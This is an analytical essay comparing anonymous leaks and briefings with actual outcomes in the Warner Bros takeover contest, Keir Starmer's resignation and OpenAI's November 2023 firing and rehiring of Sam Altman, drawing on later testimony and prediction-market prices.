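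In its rejection letter, Warner's board accused Paramount of having "consistently" misled shareholders by claiming that the Ellison family fully backed the bid, as Lichtenberg reported in *Warner Bros. shareholders were ‘consistently misled’ by Paramount* (2025). Both sides were describing the same document, a commitment from a trust that held the family's wealth, but only Paramount treated it as the family's backing. On 22 December Paramount added a personal guarantee from Larry Ellison. Warner's public criticism had probably helped to obtain this better offer, though the board still rejected it.

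### How Netflix won and then lost

The reports on 4 and 5 December that Netflix had won were accurate at the time. Warner's board had chosen Netflix, and both companies had signed an agreement. Twelve weeks later, Netflix was out of the contest. A forecaster who took those reports as settling who would own Warner mistook the current state of the contest for its outcome.

Until its shareholders voted, Warner could leave the Netflix deal for a better offer by paying Netflix $2.8 billion. Covering that fee would add about $1.07 per Warner share to the cost of a rival's bid. During the auction, Paramount had signed a confidentiality agreement that barred it from making a hostile offer for 18 months. The restriction ended if Warner agreed to sell to another buyer, so the announcement of the Netflix deal freed Paramount to make an offer directly to Warner's shareholders.

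The price comparison was also close. Netflix was offering $27.75 a share plus shares in the separate cable company, while Paramount was offering $30 for everything. Call the value of the cable company *c* dollars per Warner share. Netflix's offer was worth more only if

27.75 + *c* > 30

that is, if *c* was greater than $2.25. Materials that Warner's board received on 4 December put *c* between $0.42 and $2.09, according to Paramount. On that range Paramount's bid was higher even in the best case for Netflix. Other methods gave the cable company a higher value, and the board also considered the risk that a deal might fail. Still, the gap was small enough for a modest increase from Paramount to change the decision.

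Each bidder had also told Warner whether to expect a higher offer. On 4 December Netflix's lawyers called its proposal "best and final" and said that Netflix would withdraw unless Warner accepted before the market opened the next morning. Bidders often bluff about final offers, but Netflix never raised its price. In January it replaced the share portion of its offer with cash and eased a condition about debt, leaving the price at $27.75. Ellison's text saying that Paramount could go higher was also true. The *Financial Times* had reported the text by 8 December, so outsiders could have known this when the hostile offer appeared.

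In February Paramount offered to pay the $2.8 billion fee that Warner would owe Netflix. A day later one of Paramount's bankers called a Warner director and promised another dollar a share if the board would negotiate. The director reported the call, Warner told Netflix, and Netflix allowed Warner to talk to Paramount until 23 February. On 26 February the board decided that Paramount's $31-a-share offer was superior. The same day, Netflix gave up its right to respond with better terms.

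During those weeks, an accurate report that a third bidder had offered more than Paramount could also have badly misled readers about the likely outcome. On 18 February Warner received a "binding offer" of $32.50 a share from Nobelis Capital, a Singapore organisation. Warner's advisers could not verify that Nobelis had any significant assets or find the deposit it claimed to have made at J.P. Morgan.

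### Who gained

Warner's shareholders did best. They received $31 a share, compared with $12.54 before the first leak and the $23.50 Paramount was offering when the October reports appeared. The increase over the October offer was worth about $20 billion. The leaks contributed to it by helping to bring in Netflix, but the filings don't show how much Paramount would have paid without a competitor.

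Paramount got the company for $12 a share more than its opening offer, an increase of about $31 billion. If people on its side leaked the September story to put pressure on Warner, the leak was probably an expensive mistake. Netflix lost the studio but received the $2.8 billion fee, which Paramount paid on Warner's behalf.

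## The fall of Keir Starmer, 2025–26

Keir Starmer led Labour to a landslide in Britain's general election of July 2024 and announced his resignation as prime minister on 22 June 2026. In the months before he fell, his supporters and rivals briefed reporters about who was plotting against him, how many MPs backed them and whether he would fight. Unlike Warner and Paramount, they did not have to file a dated history afterwards, so readers can mostly check only public events, such as resignations, by-election results and Labour MPs' nominations.

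### How Labour MPs can remove a leader

Labour MPs cannot formally vote their leader out. According to the Institute for Government's *How do Labour Party leadership contests work?*, they can formally challenge the leader only if at least 20 percent of them nominate a challenger in writing, which in 2026 meant 81 of 403. The sitting leader then goes on the ballot automatically, and party members and members of affiliated organisations such as trade unions choose between the candidates. Labour MPs held a no-confidence vote in Jeremy Corbyn in 2016, but it had no formal force and he refused to resign.

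Conservative MPs can seek a confidence vote by sending private letters to a senior colleague, but Labour has no such private route, as The National's *Starmer on the brink* (2026) explained. A Labour MP who signs for a challenger therefore risks being on the losing side against a prime minister who hands out ministerial jobs. The eightieth MP to sign takes much less risk than the first. More MPs may sign if they believe the challenger has the numbers, and they may hold back if they believe he is well short. Nobody outside the challenger's team can check the count until he submits the names, so both sides can exaggerate with little risk.

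All 81 MPs must also back the same person. On 13 May 2026, at least 86 MPs wanted Starmer to go, according to Morningstar's *UK PM Starmer to meet leadership rival Wes Streeting*, but they had not united behind one challenger.

### The briefings of November 2025

By November 2025 Labour was polling very badly, and the government was two weeks from a Budget that might break its election promises. On the evening of 11 November, unnamed allies of Starmer told the BBC, *The Times*, the *Guardian* and other outlets that he would fight any challenge. They named Wes Streeting, the health secretary, as a likely challenger, and some accused him of planning to challenge Starmer after the Budget. Sources at No 10, the prime minister's office, argued that a contest would destabilise the party and cause panic in the bond markets.

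Streeting was already due to represent the government in the next morning's broadcast interviews. He denied plotting, pledged loyalty to Starmer and called for those responsible to be sacked. He said the briefers had been "watching too much Celebrity Traitors", a television game show about hidden betrayers. No 10 sources soon told the ITV journalist Robert Peston that they had not been proactively briefing about the leadership, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour MPs Say No 10 Briefing Has Increased Wes Streeting’s Chances*. Starmer backed Streeting and described the briefings as "unauthorised". But there was no leak inquiry, as Rea (2025) pointed out in the *New Statesman* article *Inside Labour’s briefing fiasco*.

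Most of the MPs who spoke to reporters thought the briefings had weakened Starmer's position. In the BBC's *Efforts to shore up Starmer's leadership may have backfired*, a senior Labour figure asked why Starmer's allies had "legitimised what was a taboo". Others told PoliticsHome that Streeting had gained support, even among MPs to his left. An aide told Rea that a challenge before Christmas was still unlikely, but more likely than it had been a day earlier. These sources were also anonymous, and Starmer's critics had reason to call the episode a disaster, but the verdict is more credible because loyalists and members of his own faction agreed.

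MPs already knew that Streeting was ambitious. The briefings probably backfired because they revealed that people close to the prime minister thought a challenge was plausible enough to warn against.

### Who briefed, and why

Many Labour insiders immediately blamed Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's chief of staff. Rea found nothing to suggest that he was personally behind the briefings, and one insider told her that McSweeney was not involved. The case against him was weak, since it seems to have rested on his job and his reputation as a strategist.

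The briefing seems more likely to have been a group effort than the work of one aide. Several outlets received similar stories on the same evening, and one of them, the BBC, described "an extraordinary briefing operation" by the prime minister's allies. A minister did speculate to PoliticsHome that an aide must have "gone rogue", which would fit Starmer's word "unauthorised", and a single aide could have made all the calls.

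Starmer may also have known roughly what his allies were doing without approving the details. The same minister thought he might be only "vaguely aware" of it. That would make the briefings what Pozen calls a "pleak", somewhere between a leak and a plant. This is probably the best explanation, since it is consistent with both Starmer's denial and the scale of the operation. The lack of an inquiry adds little evidence, because leaders rarely punish leaks.

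No 10's denials were narrower than they first appear. According to Rea, Downing Street maintained that it was not the source of any of the allegations against Streeting. Its staff could still have told reporters that Starmer would fight. "Not proactively briefing" also does not rule out an aide answering a reporter's question. Streeting's camp was sceptical of the denials because the original stories had cited "No 10 sources" and "Starmer's team".

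According to the BBC, the allies wanted to deter a contest by reminding MPs how damaging it would be. The warning about bond markets supports this explanation, since it was aimed at MPs who were thinking of removing Starmer. But deterring them did not require naming Streeting. LabourList (2025), a news site that covers the party, guessed that the briefers wanted to force him to declare his loyalty on air, but pointed out that he had already done so repeatedly. Another possibility is simple hostility to a rival.

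Later events confirmed only part of what the allies said. Nobody challenged Starmer after the Budget, and most MPs LabourList spoke to had said no coup was imminent. Streeting did break with Starmer six months later, in May. The Irish Examiner's *Wes Streeting quits UK government and calls on Keir Starmer to resign* (2026) reports that he had long been gathering support by then. He might have started before November, or the briefings might have shown him how much support he had, so the break does not prove that his denial in November was false.

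### Claimed numbers in May 2026

Labour lost nearly 1,500 council seats in the elections of 7 May 2026 and also did very badly in Scotland and Wales. *The Times* then published a leaked message that Catherine West, a backbench MP, had sent to a Labour WhatsApp group. West responded by telling the BBC that she would seek the 81 names herself unless a cabinet minister came forward. She never forced a contest, but told Green (2026), in *The woman who forced Labour’s hand*, that she had been providing "some element of cover" for others who wanted to stand.

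On 12 May, four junior ministers resigned and more than 100 backbenchers signed a letter saying this was no time for a leadership contest. Even that public list was an unreliable count of Starmer's supporters. A handful of the signatories privately wanted him to go, according to The Spectator's *Wes Streeting prepares to challenge Starmer* (2026), and some MPs complained that organisers had added their names without permission.

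On the morning of 13 May Streeting met Starmer for less than 20 minutes. *The Times* reported that Streeting had told allies he was preparing to quit, and one of them told the paper, "He's going tomorrow." A source close to Streeting told the *Guardian* that he would resign on Thursday 14 May and launch a leadership bid. Starmer's spokesperson said the prime minister had "full confidence" in Streeting (Alliance News, *PM has "full confidence" in Streeting despite leadership talk*, 2026). Streeting's team did not deny that he was about to resign.

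The two camps gave very different figures for Streeting's support among MPs. GB News' *Labour leadership contest explained* quoted allies who claimed he had almost 100. RTÉ's *Streeting draws knife but yet to strike in leadership bid* reported that his allies indicated he was confident of having the 81 he needed, while sources close to Starmer suggested he did not have even half that number. On the day itself, PoliticsHome's *Streeting Allies Say He Is Set To Resign* described him as "scrambling" to find the 81.

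Both sides may have been telling the truth. Suppose that 95 MPs would have signed for Streeting if sure a contest was coming, but only 35 were willing to sign before anyone else had. Streeting's allies could truthfully say that he had 95 supporters, and Starmer's that he had fewer than half of the 81 signatures. The *Guardian*'s source came close to admitting this in the story the Irish Examiner carried as *Allies of Wes Streeting say he will launch challenge of Keir Starmer* (2026), saying that "No one has the numbers till the bell is struck" and that "even canvassing isn't real".

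Streeting resigned on 14 May but did not launch a challenge, instead calling on Starmer to stand down and allow a contest. *UK PM Starmer on brink as Streeting quits* (Wingate, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether he had the 81 supporters he needed. His allies had spent a day and a half saying he would challenge Starmer, so the obvious inference is that he was short of firm signatures that day. But he might also have preferred a vacancy to running against a sitting prime minister.

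In mid-June Streeting made the claim in his own name, insisting that he had the 80 MPs he needed, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Streeting prepared to trigger Labour leadership contest as early as next week*. A false claim damages a person's credibility more when made by name than when made anonymously, but Streeting never had to prove his. *Wes Streeting backs Andy Burnham in leadership election* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that he endorsed Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, on the day Starmer resigned.

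Another rumour that week concerned Burnham. He was the most popular alternative to Starmer but could not stand for leader because he was not an MP. On 13 May his allies suggested that they had found him a seat. Early the next morning, the Press Association judged that his chances of returning to Parliament had receded. Two Manchester MPs linked to the plan by rumour had denied that they were standing down, according to Alliance News' *UK Labour turmoil continues as Streeting mulls leadership challenge* (2026). Later that day Josh Simons, the MP for Makerfield, gave up his seat for Burnham. The two denials were apparently true, but they did not rule out another MP standing down.

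### Whether Starmer would fight or resign

On 7 June the BBC and *The Sun* cited unnamed MPs who said Starmer had been phoning supporters to say he would "fight" any contest. *The Sun* described him as "hell-bent" on running against Burnham. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said much the same on the record that day, according to the South China Morning Post's *Keir Starmer will be ‘part of’ any Labour leadership race, deputy says* (2026). Burnham won the Makerfield by-election on 18 June, and the next day Starmer again said he would fight.

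Late on Saturday 20 June, the *Observer* reported that Starmer was expected to resign on Monday and to set out a timetable for leaving. It said he was discussing the matter with his wife at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, before making a final decision. A government source told Reuters that Starmer remained focused on his job, and pointed to his earlier statements, according to the South China Morning Post's *Report says Starmer ready to quit* (2026).

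On Sunday evening, Rea (2026) wrote in *Will Keir Starmer resign?* that Westminster widely expected Starmer to announce his exit, probably the next day. She understood that he had still not made a final decision. On Monday morning, his chief of staff told Downing Street staff that Starmer would resign that day, and he did.

The weekend's accounts could all be true. Senior Labour figures could have expected a resignation on Saturday while Starmer was still undecided on Sunday. The government source could have been right that he was getting on with the job, because a prime minister keeps working until he leaves. A resignation on Monday does not show that he had already made up his mind on Saturday, because he could have decided in between.

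Reports of Starmer's repeated vows to fight were also poor evidence about whether he would still be prime minister in July. He had promised to fight only if someone triggered a contest, and nobody did so before he resigned. He might have meant it in early June and changed his mind after the by-election. But if he had already been planning to go, he would probably have said the same thing, because he would have lost his remaining authority by admitting it.

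The table separates report accuracy from outcome.

| Report | Accurate when published? | Did the event follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November: Starmer will fight any challenge | Probably | No; he resigned before anyone triggered one |
| 11 November: Streeting is plotting to move after the Budget | Unproven, and he denied it | No; he broke with Starmer six months later |
| 13 May: Streeting will resign the next day | Yes | Yes |
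| 13 May: Streeting will launch a leadership bid | Unknown; he may have intended to | No |
| 13–14 May: Streeting has 81 MPs, or almost 100 | Unknown | He never submitted the names |
| 14 May: Streeting has less than half of the 81 | Unknown | He never submitted the names |
| 7 June: Starmer would fight any contest | Probably; Lammy confirmed the position publicly | No |
| 20 June: Starmer is expected to resign on Monday | Yes about the expectation, though he may not have decided | Yes |
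| 20 June: Starmer is still focused on the job | Probably, but it was nearly empty | He resigned two days later |

Reports that gave a date for a specific act did best in this small sample. A report that "he will resign on Thursday" can be checked by Thursday night. The most reliable report came on the Monday morning, when Jarvis (2026) relayed a *New Statesman* story in *Keir Starmer to resign today, chief of staff tells Downing Street staff*. By then Starmer had made the decision and his chief of staff had told the staff, so the reporter no longer had to guess his intentions.

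### How the prediction market reacted

Polymarket, an online prediction market, let people bet on when Starmer would go. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 67 cents implies a probability of about 67 percent. Orrery's *Starmer out by June 30, 2026?* (2026) and later pages on the same site contain snapshots of the prices.

| Time (GMT) | Recent news | Chance he would be out by 30 June |
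|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 02:02 | Scores of MPs had called for him to go | 67% |
| 13 May, about 18:20 | He had survived the day before; *The Times* had reported that Streeting would quit | 47% |
| 14 May, 18:24 | Streeting had resigned without launching a challenge | 35% |
| 21 June, 02:23 | The *Observer* had reported that he was expected to resign on Monday | 88% |

The first price was 35 percentage points higher than a day earlier. As Starmer held on, it fell by 20 points in less than two days, despite the briefing that Streeting was about to move. Orrery recorded another 12-point drop by the evening of 14 May, even though Streeting had resigned. The sources had been right that he would quit, but traders evidently cared more that no challenge had come.

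In June the *Observer*'s report seems to have changed traders' views of when Starmer would go more than their views of whether he would. In the 24 hours to 02:23 on 21 June, the chance that he would be out by the 30th rose from 67 to 88 percent. The chance that he would be out by the 22nd rose from about 25 to 65 percent, according to Orrery's *Starmer out by June 26, 2026?* (2026). Other news also reached traders that weekend, so the whole movement cannot be attributed to the report. For the 26 June contract, announcing his departure counted as being "out", even though Starmer would stay in office until Labour had chosen a successor.

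### Did the briefings change the outcome?

The case that leaks contributed to Starmer's fall starts in November, when his own allies made it normal to discuss a challenge and gave Streeting a chance to look like the injured party. In May, a leaked message helped push West into an open challenge while more prominent rivals hesitated. The reports of 20 and 21 June may then have made the resignation harder to avoid, because allies who think a leader is finished stop defending him. Rea described a growing sense of inevitability that weekend and said friends and allies had concluded it was "game over".

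But Starmer had larger problems. *Live reaction from MPs and party figures as Starmer announces resignation* (Green, 2026) attributed the pressure on him to the May elections and the Mandelson affair. Starmer had made Peter Mandelson ambassador to Washington, then dismissed him over his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. McSweeney resigned over the appointment in February 2026. According to the BBC, Labour MPs had generally assumed even before the November briefings that the critical moment would come after the May elections. It did, so the briefings do not seem to have brought the crisis forward.

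The public count of Starmer's opponents did not change much during the last five weeks. By 14 May, 103 Labour MPs had called for him to resign or set a timetable. On 20 June Reuters still put the number at more than 100. The main change was that Burnham had won a seat and could now stand against Starmer. Some MPs may have turned against Starmer privately, but the by-election is a simpler explanation of why he survived in May and fell in June.

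On balance, the briefings were not the main cause of Starmer's fall. They probably weakened him somewhat in November and may have hastened the final announcement by a few days. There is little reason to think he would have survived the summer without them, given the election results and an eligible rival who was more popular.

They may have had more influence on who replaced him. If Streeting had produced 81 names on 14 May, the contest could have started before Burnham was eligible to stand. Starmer's side claimed that Streeting did not have even half that number, which may have discouraged MPs from signing, although nobody has shown that it did. Starmer gained five weeks, and Burnham had time to get into Parliament. In July 379 Labour MPs nominated Burnham, which left too few for any other candidate to reach 81. He became party leader on 17 July and prime minister three days later.

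## OpenAI, November 2023: five days of leaks and the later sworn record

Several of the people who fought for control of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in November 2023 have since testified under oath, which nobody has had to do about the last weeks of Starmer's leadership. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November and agreed to take him back late the following Tuesday. In between, unnamed people kept giving reporters accounts of the negotiations.

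The sworn evidence exists because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, sued Altman and the company for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026, and the jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk's lawyers tried to make Altman look dishonest and OpenAI's lawyers tried to make the old board look careless, so each side drew out the testimony that suited it. The witnesses were also recalling events from about two or more years earlier. The text messages the lawyers produced are better evidence, because people wrote them during the crisis and not for a court.

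### The board and its announcement

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including its profit-making arm. The board could fire the chief executive if, for instance, it thought the company was commercialising dangerous technology too fast (Fortune, 2023). Its six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and company president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research organisation in Washington.

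Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that on 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman and said he would stay at the company, but he resigned within hours.

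The announcement took almost everyone by surprise. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and Toner later said that the directors had discussed it for weeks. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court he had no idea the dismissal was coming, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The four directors had kept their discussions secret, so a forecaster relying on leaks would have had no warning.

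### Saturday: a board that had "agreed in principle" to resign

On Saturday The Verge (2023) reported that the board was discussing Altman's return, citing "multiple people familiar with the matter". One of them said Altman was "ambivalent" and would want significant changes to how the board governed the company. The Verge later added a claim from "a source close to Altman" that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman and Brockman return. The source said the board had then wavered and missed a deadline of 5 p.m. Pacific time, by which many employees were set to quit.

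Altman's testimony supports the description of his mood. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported him saying that he was angry and hurt and at first did not want to go back, then decided he would if the old board left. He also testified that he had discussed returning with board members by phone, according to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, so there were real talks.

The claim that the board had agreed to resign is harder to settle. In a private text to Murati on Sunday night, Altman asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He had little reason to invent this, since Murati was dealing with the board herself. On Monday morning, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning. Scott answered, "For real this time?", so he had evidently heard something similar before.

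According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board in Talks With Sam Altman for Possible Return*, Bloomberg reported on Tuesday that the directors had largely refused to communicate with Altman over the weekend. Sutskever testified that the board agreed to resign and restore Altman "later in the week".

Most likely, one or more directors discussed the terms on which they would leave, and Altman's side described an unfinished negotiation as an agreement. D'Angelo was probably one of them. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to accept a particular make-up for the new board, and that Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. A director could honestly agree to resign once the two sides had found acceptable successors, and then not resign because they never found any.

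On Sunday afternoon, Bloomberg's *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) also reported that the board had "agreed in principle to step down" but had so far refused to do so officially. The two stories may have had a *shared source*, meaning one person or camp behind several reports that look independent. The Bloomberg article does not attribute its statement about the board to anyone, and some of its other information came from people familiar with Altman's thinking.

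The Saturday deadline passed without the threatened mass resignations. Three senior researchers had already told associates that they were leaving, according to The Information, a technology news site, and Patel and Lawler wrote on The Verge that a mass departure might come soon. On Sunday, The Verge's *It's the endgame for Sam Altman's potential return to OpenAI* (2023) cited a source close to Altman who said that he had set another 5 p.m. deadline, which also passed. Altman's side was using the deadlines to bargain and could extend them whenever it liked, so they were poor evidence of when the contest would end.

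Other stories that day added to the pressure. According to Fortune (2023), several unnamed people told Forbes that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. The *New York Times* reported that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company to investors. They may well have been, but Altman never had to start one, and the prospect gave him more leverage with the board.

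### Sunday: a new chief executive

Bloomberg's Sunday story said a decision to restore Altman "could come quickly". Within hours the directors instead chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Bloomberg and The Verge reported the appointment that night. The Verge relied on one unnamed person. OpenAI confirmed the appointment on Monday.

Murati texted Altman the news. She told him that things were "directionally very bad" and that the directors wanted someone other than her as the new chief executive that night. When he asked who it was, she answered "rando twitch guy". Field puts this part of the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. But news organisations had named Shear on Sunday evening, and Altman was still asking who it was, so the times on the exhibit may be in a different time zone from the events.

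The Shear report was accurate and came from someone in a position to know, but it was a bad guide to who would be running OpenAI by the end of the week. Bloomberg's earlier story suggested that a quick restoration was possible, and the board rejected one soon afterward. However, several of the story's sources correctly said that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would join the new board.

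Named sources did no better at predicting the outcome. Early on Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Later that day, he admitted on CNBC that neither had officially become an employee. Both returned to OpenAI within days.

### Monday: the approach to Anthropic

On Monday The Information reported that OpenAI's board had proposed a merger to Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. According to the summary in CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have replaced Altman but turned the offer down.

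Sutskever confirmed the main point in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He recalled a call between the board and Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* (Drew), The Information's own later report, highlighted his statement that Anthropic had expressed "excitement" about the idea. Anthropic also raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and the talks ended almost at once.

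The participants disagree about the rest. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or the reverse, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied publicly that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about her colleagues' support. Sutskever was under oath and Toner was not, but she knew her own conduct better than he did. Neither disputes that the call took place, so The Information was right about the approach, but the claim that OpenAI's board initiated it remains unproven.

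The merger story appeared a day or two after the events it described, when the idea had already been abandoned. It could still have helped a careful reader judge whether the board had given in to Altman. If the directors were talking to Anthropic that weekend about new leadership for OpenAI, they had not simply given in, whatever they had agreed in principle.

### The letter about a breakthrough

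After Altman's return was settled, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter who said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources called the letter and the algorithm key developments before the firing. Lower in the article, Reuters qualified this account by noting that the letter was one factor in a longer list of grievances and that its reporters had not been able to see a copy.

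Alex Heath of The Verge then published a denial from one person familiar with the matter, who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. In *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post collecting that week's coverage, the critic Nick Heer noted that the denial had one source and Reuters' report had two. He also pointed out that the dispute was about a letter, and that people could take either side without believing in the breakthrough.

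Part of the Reuters story was true. After the agency asked for comment, OpenAI acknowledged in an email to staff that it had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some employees thought might be a breakthrough. No one has yet proved that researchers sent the board a letter about it.

The claim that the letter helped cause the firing now looks doubtful. In December 2023 Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the decision was about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). A law firm that investigated for the new board also concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported that Toner, at the trial, described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour. Sutskever, who as chief scientist should have known about any breakthrough, had given the outside directors a 52-page memo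 before the firing. In it he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another.

The single source was probably closer to the truth about the cause of the firing than Reuters' two sources were. Reuters' sources may have known about a letter expressing concern and guessed that it was the reason for the firing, which the board had refused to explain.

Early reports that the firing grew out of arguments about safety had a similar problem. OpenAI employees did disagree about how fast to release products, as The Information reported on the first day. Toner also accused Altman of giving the board false information about the company's safety procedures. But her complaint was that the directors could not rely on what he told them, which is different from a dispute over how dangerous the technology was.

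### How two prediction markets followed the news

Traders could bet on Altman's return on at least two sites. Polymarket had a contract on whether he would be back as chief executive by the end of the year, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters*. Kalshi ran a market on who OpenAI's new chief executive would be. The table lists the prices that CoinDesk and Kalshi published. A dash means they gave no figure for that time.

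| US time | News | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday night | Reports of Shear's appointment | 10% | – |
| Monday, around midday | Employees were signing a letter threatening to quit | 18% | – |
| Monday afternoon | Most of the staff had signed | 48–53% | – |
| Monday evening | Bloomberg reported intensive talks to reunite the company | 55% | About 60% |
| Tuesday morning | Talks continued | – | About 60% |
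| Tuesday afternoon | Bloomberg reported that D'Angelo was taking part | – | Peak of 88% |
| Tuesday, close of trading | OpenAI had not yet announced the deal | – | 76% |

Polymarket's 10 percent and Kalshi's 60 percent come from different times, so the difference between them isn't evidence that Kalshi's traders understood the crisis much better. On Monday evening, when Kalshi was near 60 percent, Polymarket was at about 55.

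Several ordinary differences could explain it. The contracts were on different questions, and Polymarket's had a deadline at the end of December. Traders had bet only $210,579 on the Polymarket contract by then, so a few people could have moved the price. Polymarket had also barred American customers since 2022, while Kalshi served them under US regulation, which made it harder to buy on the cheaper site and sell on the more expensive one.

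Kalshi wrote in its newsletter that Altman's return was "a foregone conclusion" for its traders and that they had been optimistic from the start. Its own prices don't support the first claim, because at 60 cents traders still saw a 40 percent chance that he would not get the job. We can't check the second claim without knowing when the market opened. If trading began on Monday, Kalshi's traders never had to react to the Shear report, which would have tested their optimism more than any other news that weekend.

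Polymarket's traders did face that test. Their 10 percent price for Altman's return was reasonable, because the board had just hired a replacement. His return doesn't show that the price was wrong, since events with a 10 percent chance do happen. The price then rose to 55 percent in about a day, multiplying the implied odds by eleven. CoinDesk linked only the last part of the rise to Bloomberg's sourced report. The price had already reached about 50 percent on Monday afternoon, when the most important new information was public and came from named people. Hundreds of employees had signed a letter, and one of the directors had joined them.

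A second Polymarket contract, with much less money in it, gave Shear a 68 percent chance of being chief executive at the end of the week. This was consistent with the 55 percent for Altman, even though the two add up to 123 percent, because the contracts had different deadlines. Together they implied at least a 23 percent chance that Shear would last the week and Altman would return later in the year, but Altman was back by Wednesday.

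### Who was talking to reporters

Most of the people who supplied these stories wanted Altman back. The table lists some of the main stories. The last column is a judgement based on how each reporter described the source and who would have had the information.

| Story | Source as described | Probable side |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, Friday: staff had argued about safety | People with knowledge of the situation | Unclear |
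| The Verge, Saturday: the board agreed in principle to resign | A source close to Altman | Altman |
| Forbes, Saturday: investors plan a pressure campaign | Multiple anonymous sources | Investors who wanted Altman back |
| *New York Times*, Saturday: Altman is pitching a new company | Three unnamed people | Altman or possible investors |
| Bloomberg, Sunday: talks have reached an impasse | People familiar with the negotiations and with Altman's thinking | Mostly Altman |
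| Eric Newcomer, a newsletter writer, that weekend: some directors could not believe Altman | "Sources" | The board, or someone sympathetic to it |
| Reuters, Monday: investors consider suing the board | Sources familiar with the matter | Investors |
| Axios, Tuesday: the outgoing directors won some concessions | A source familiar with their thinking | The board |

This is only a selection of what was published, but the imbalance is clear. Executives, investors and hundreds of employees supported Altman, and many of them were willing to talk. The board had four members, one of whom changed sides.

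McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were also phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She was repeating what others had told the board, so this is weaker evidence than her account of her own views. But employees had used the word "coup" in questions to Sutskever on the first afternoon, and Business Insider later reported that a coup was the prevailing theory inside the company.

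The sourcing was one-sided, but most of what Altman's allies said about his own position was accurate. They were much less reliable about the board's decisions, which they could see only through negotiations in which both sides were bluffing. They also had no reason to describe the complaints against him.

The few reports from the board's side proved well founded. Newcomer wrote that some directors felt they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what Altman was saying. McCauley later said almost the same thing under oath: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A *Wall Street Journal* story that harmed the board was also true. It reported that when executives warned the board that its actions could destroy the company, Toner replied that this "would actually be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed the exchange in his deposition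 and thought she had put it even more directly.

### Why the board said so little

Before the firing, Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing message, because he worried that it would leak. He did not show it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions about his removal "disappear". Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors expected Altman to fight back if he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

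That does not explain why the directors stayed so vague afterwards. Altman testified that they would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid, and Nadella said he could not get clear answers either. In a second statement on Sunday, the board called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and accused Altman of a lack of transparency, but gave no examples.

The board's case was hard to make partly because it rested on many small incidents. Toner said that Altman could explain away any one of them, but that together they had destroyed the directors' trust. Business Insider reported that Sutskever told staff Altman had given two people the same project, and had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Employees found this unconvincing. Yet the first example resembles a complaint in Sutskever's memo, which accused Altman of telling him and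 another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The leaked explanation seems to have been genuine, but it sounded too trivial to justify firing the chief executive.

A fuller explanation would also have exposed the executives who had complained. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says that the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. The board could hardly make its best case without identifying the executives who were its main witnesses.

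The directors may have had legal worries too. Reuters reported on Monday that investors were considering legal action against them, and Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman. These reasons are plausible, but they come largely from people defending a decision that went badly. Sutskever's explanation was less flattering: he testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

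### Murati's part in the firing

Reporters covered Murati's actions that weekend well. Bloomberg listed her among the executives pressing the board to resign, and The Verge described her as publicly aligned with Altman. She was the first to sign the staff letter. None of the main stories explained that she had also supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and reports of her role began to surface only months later.

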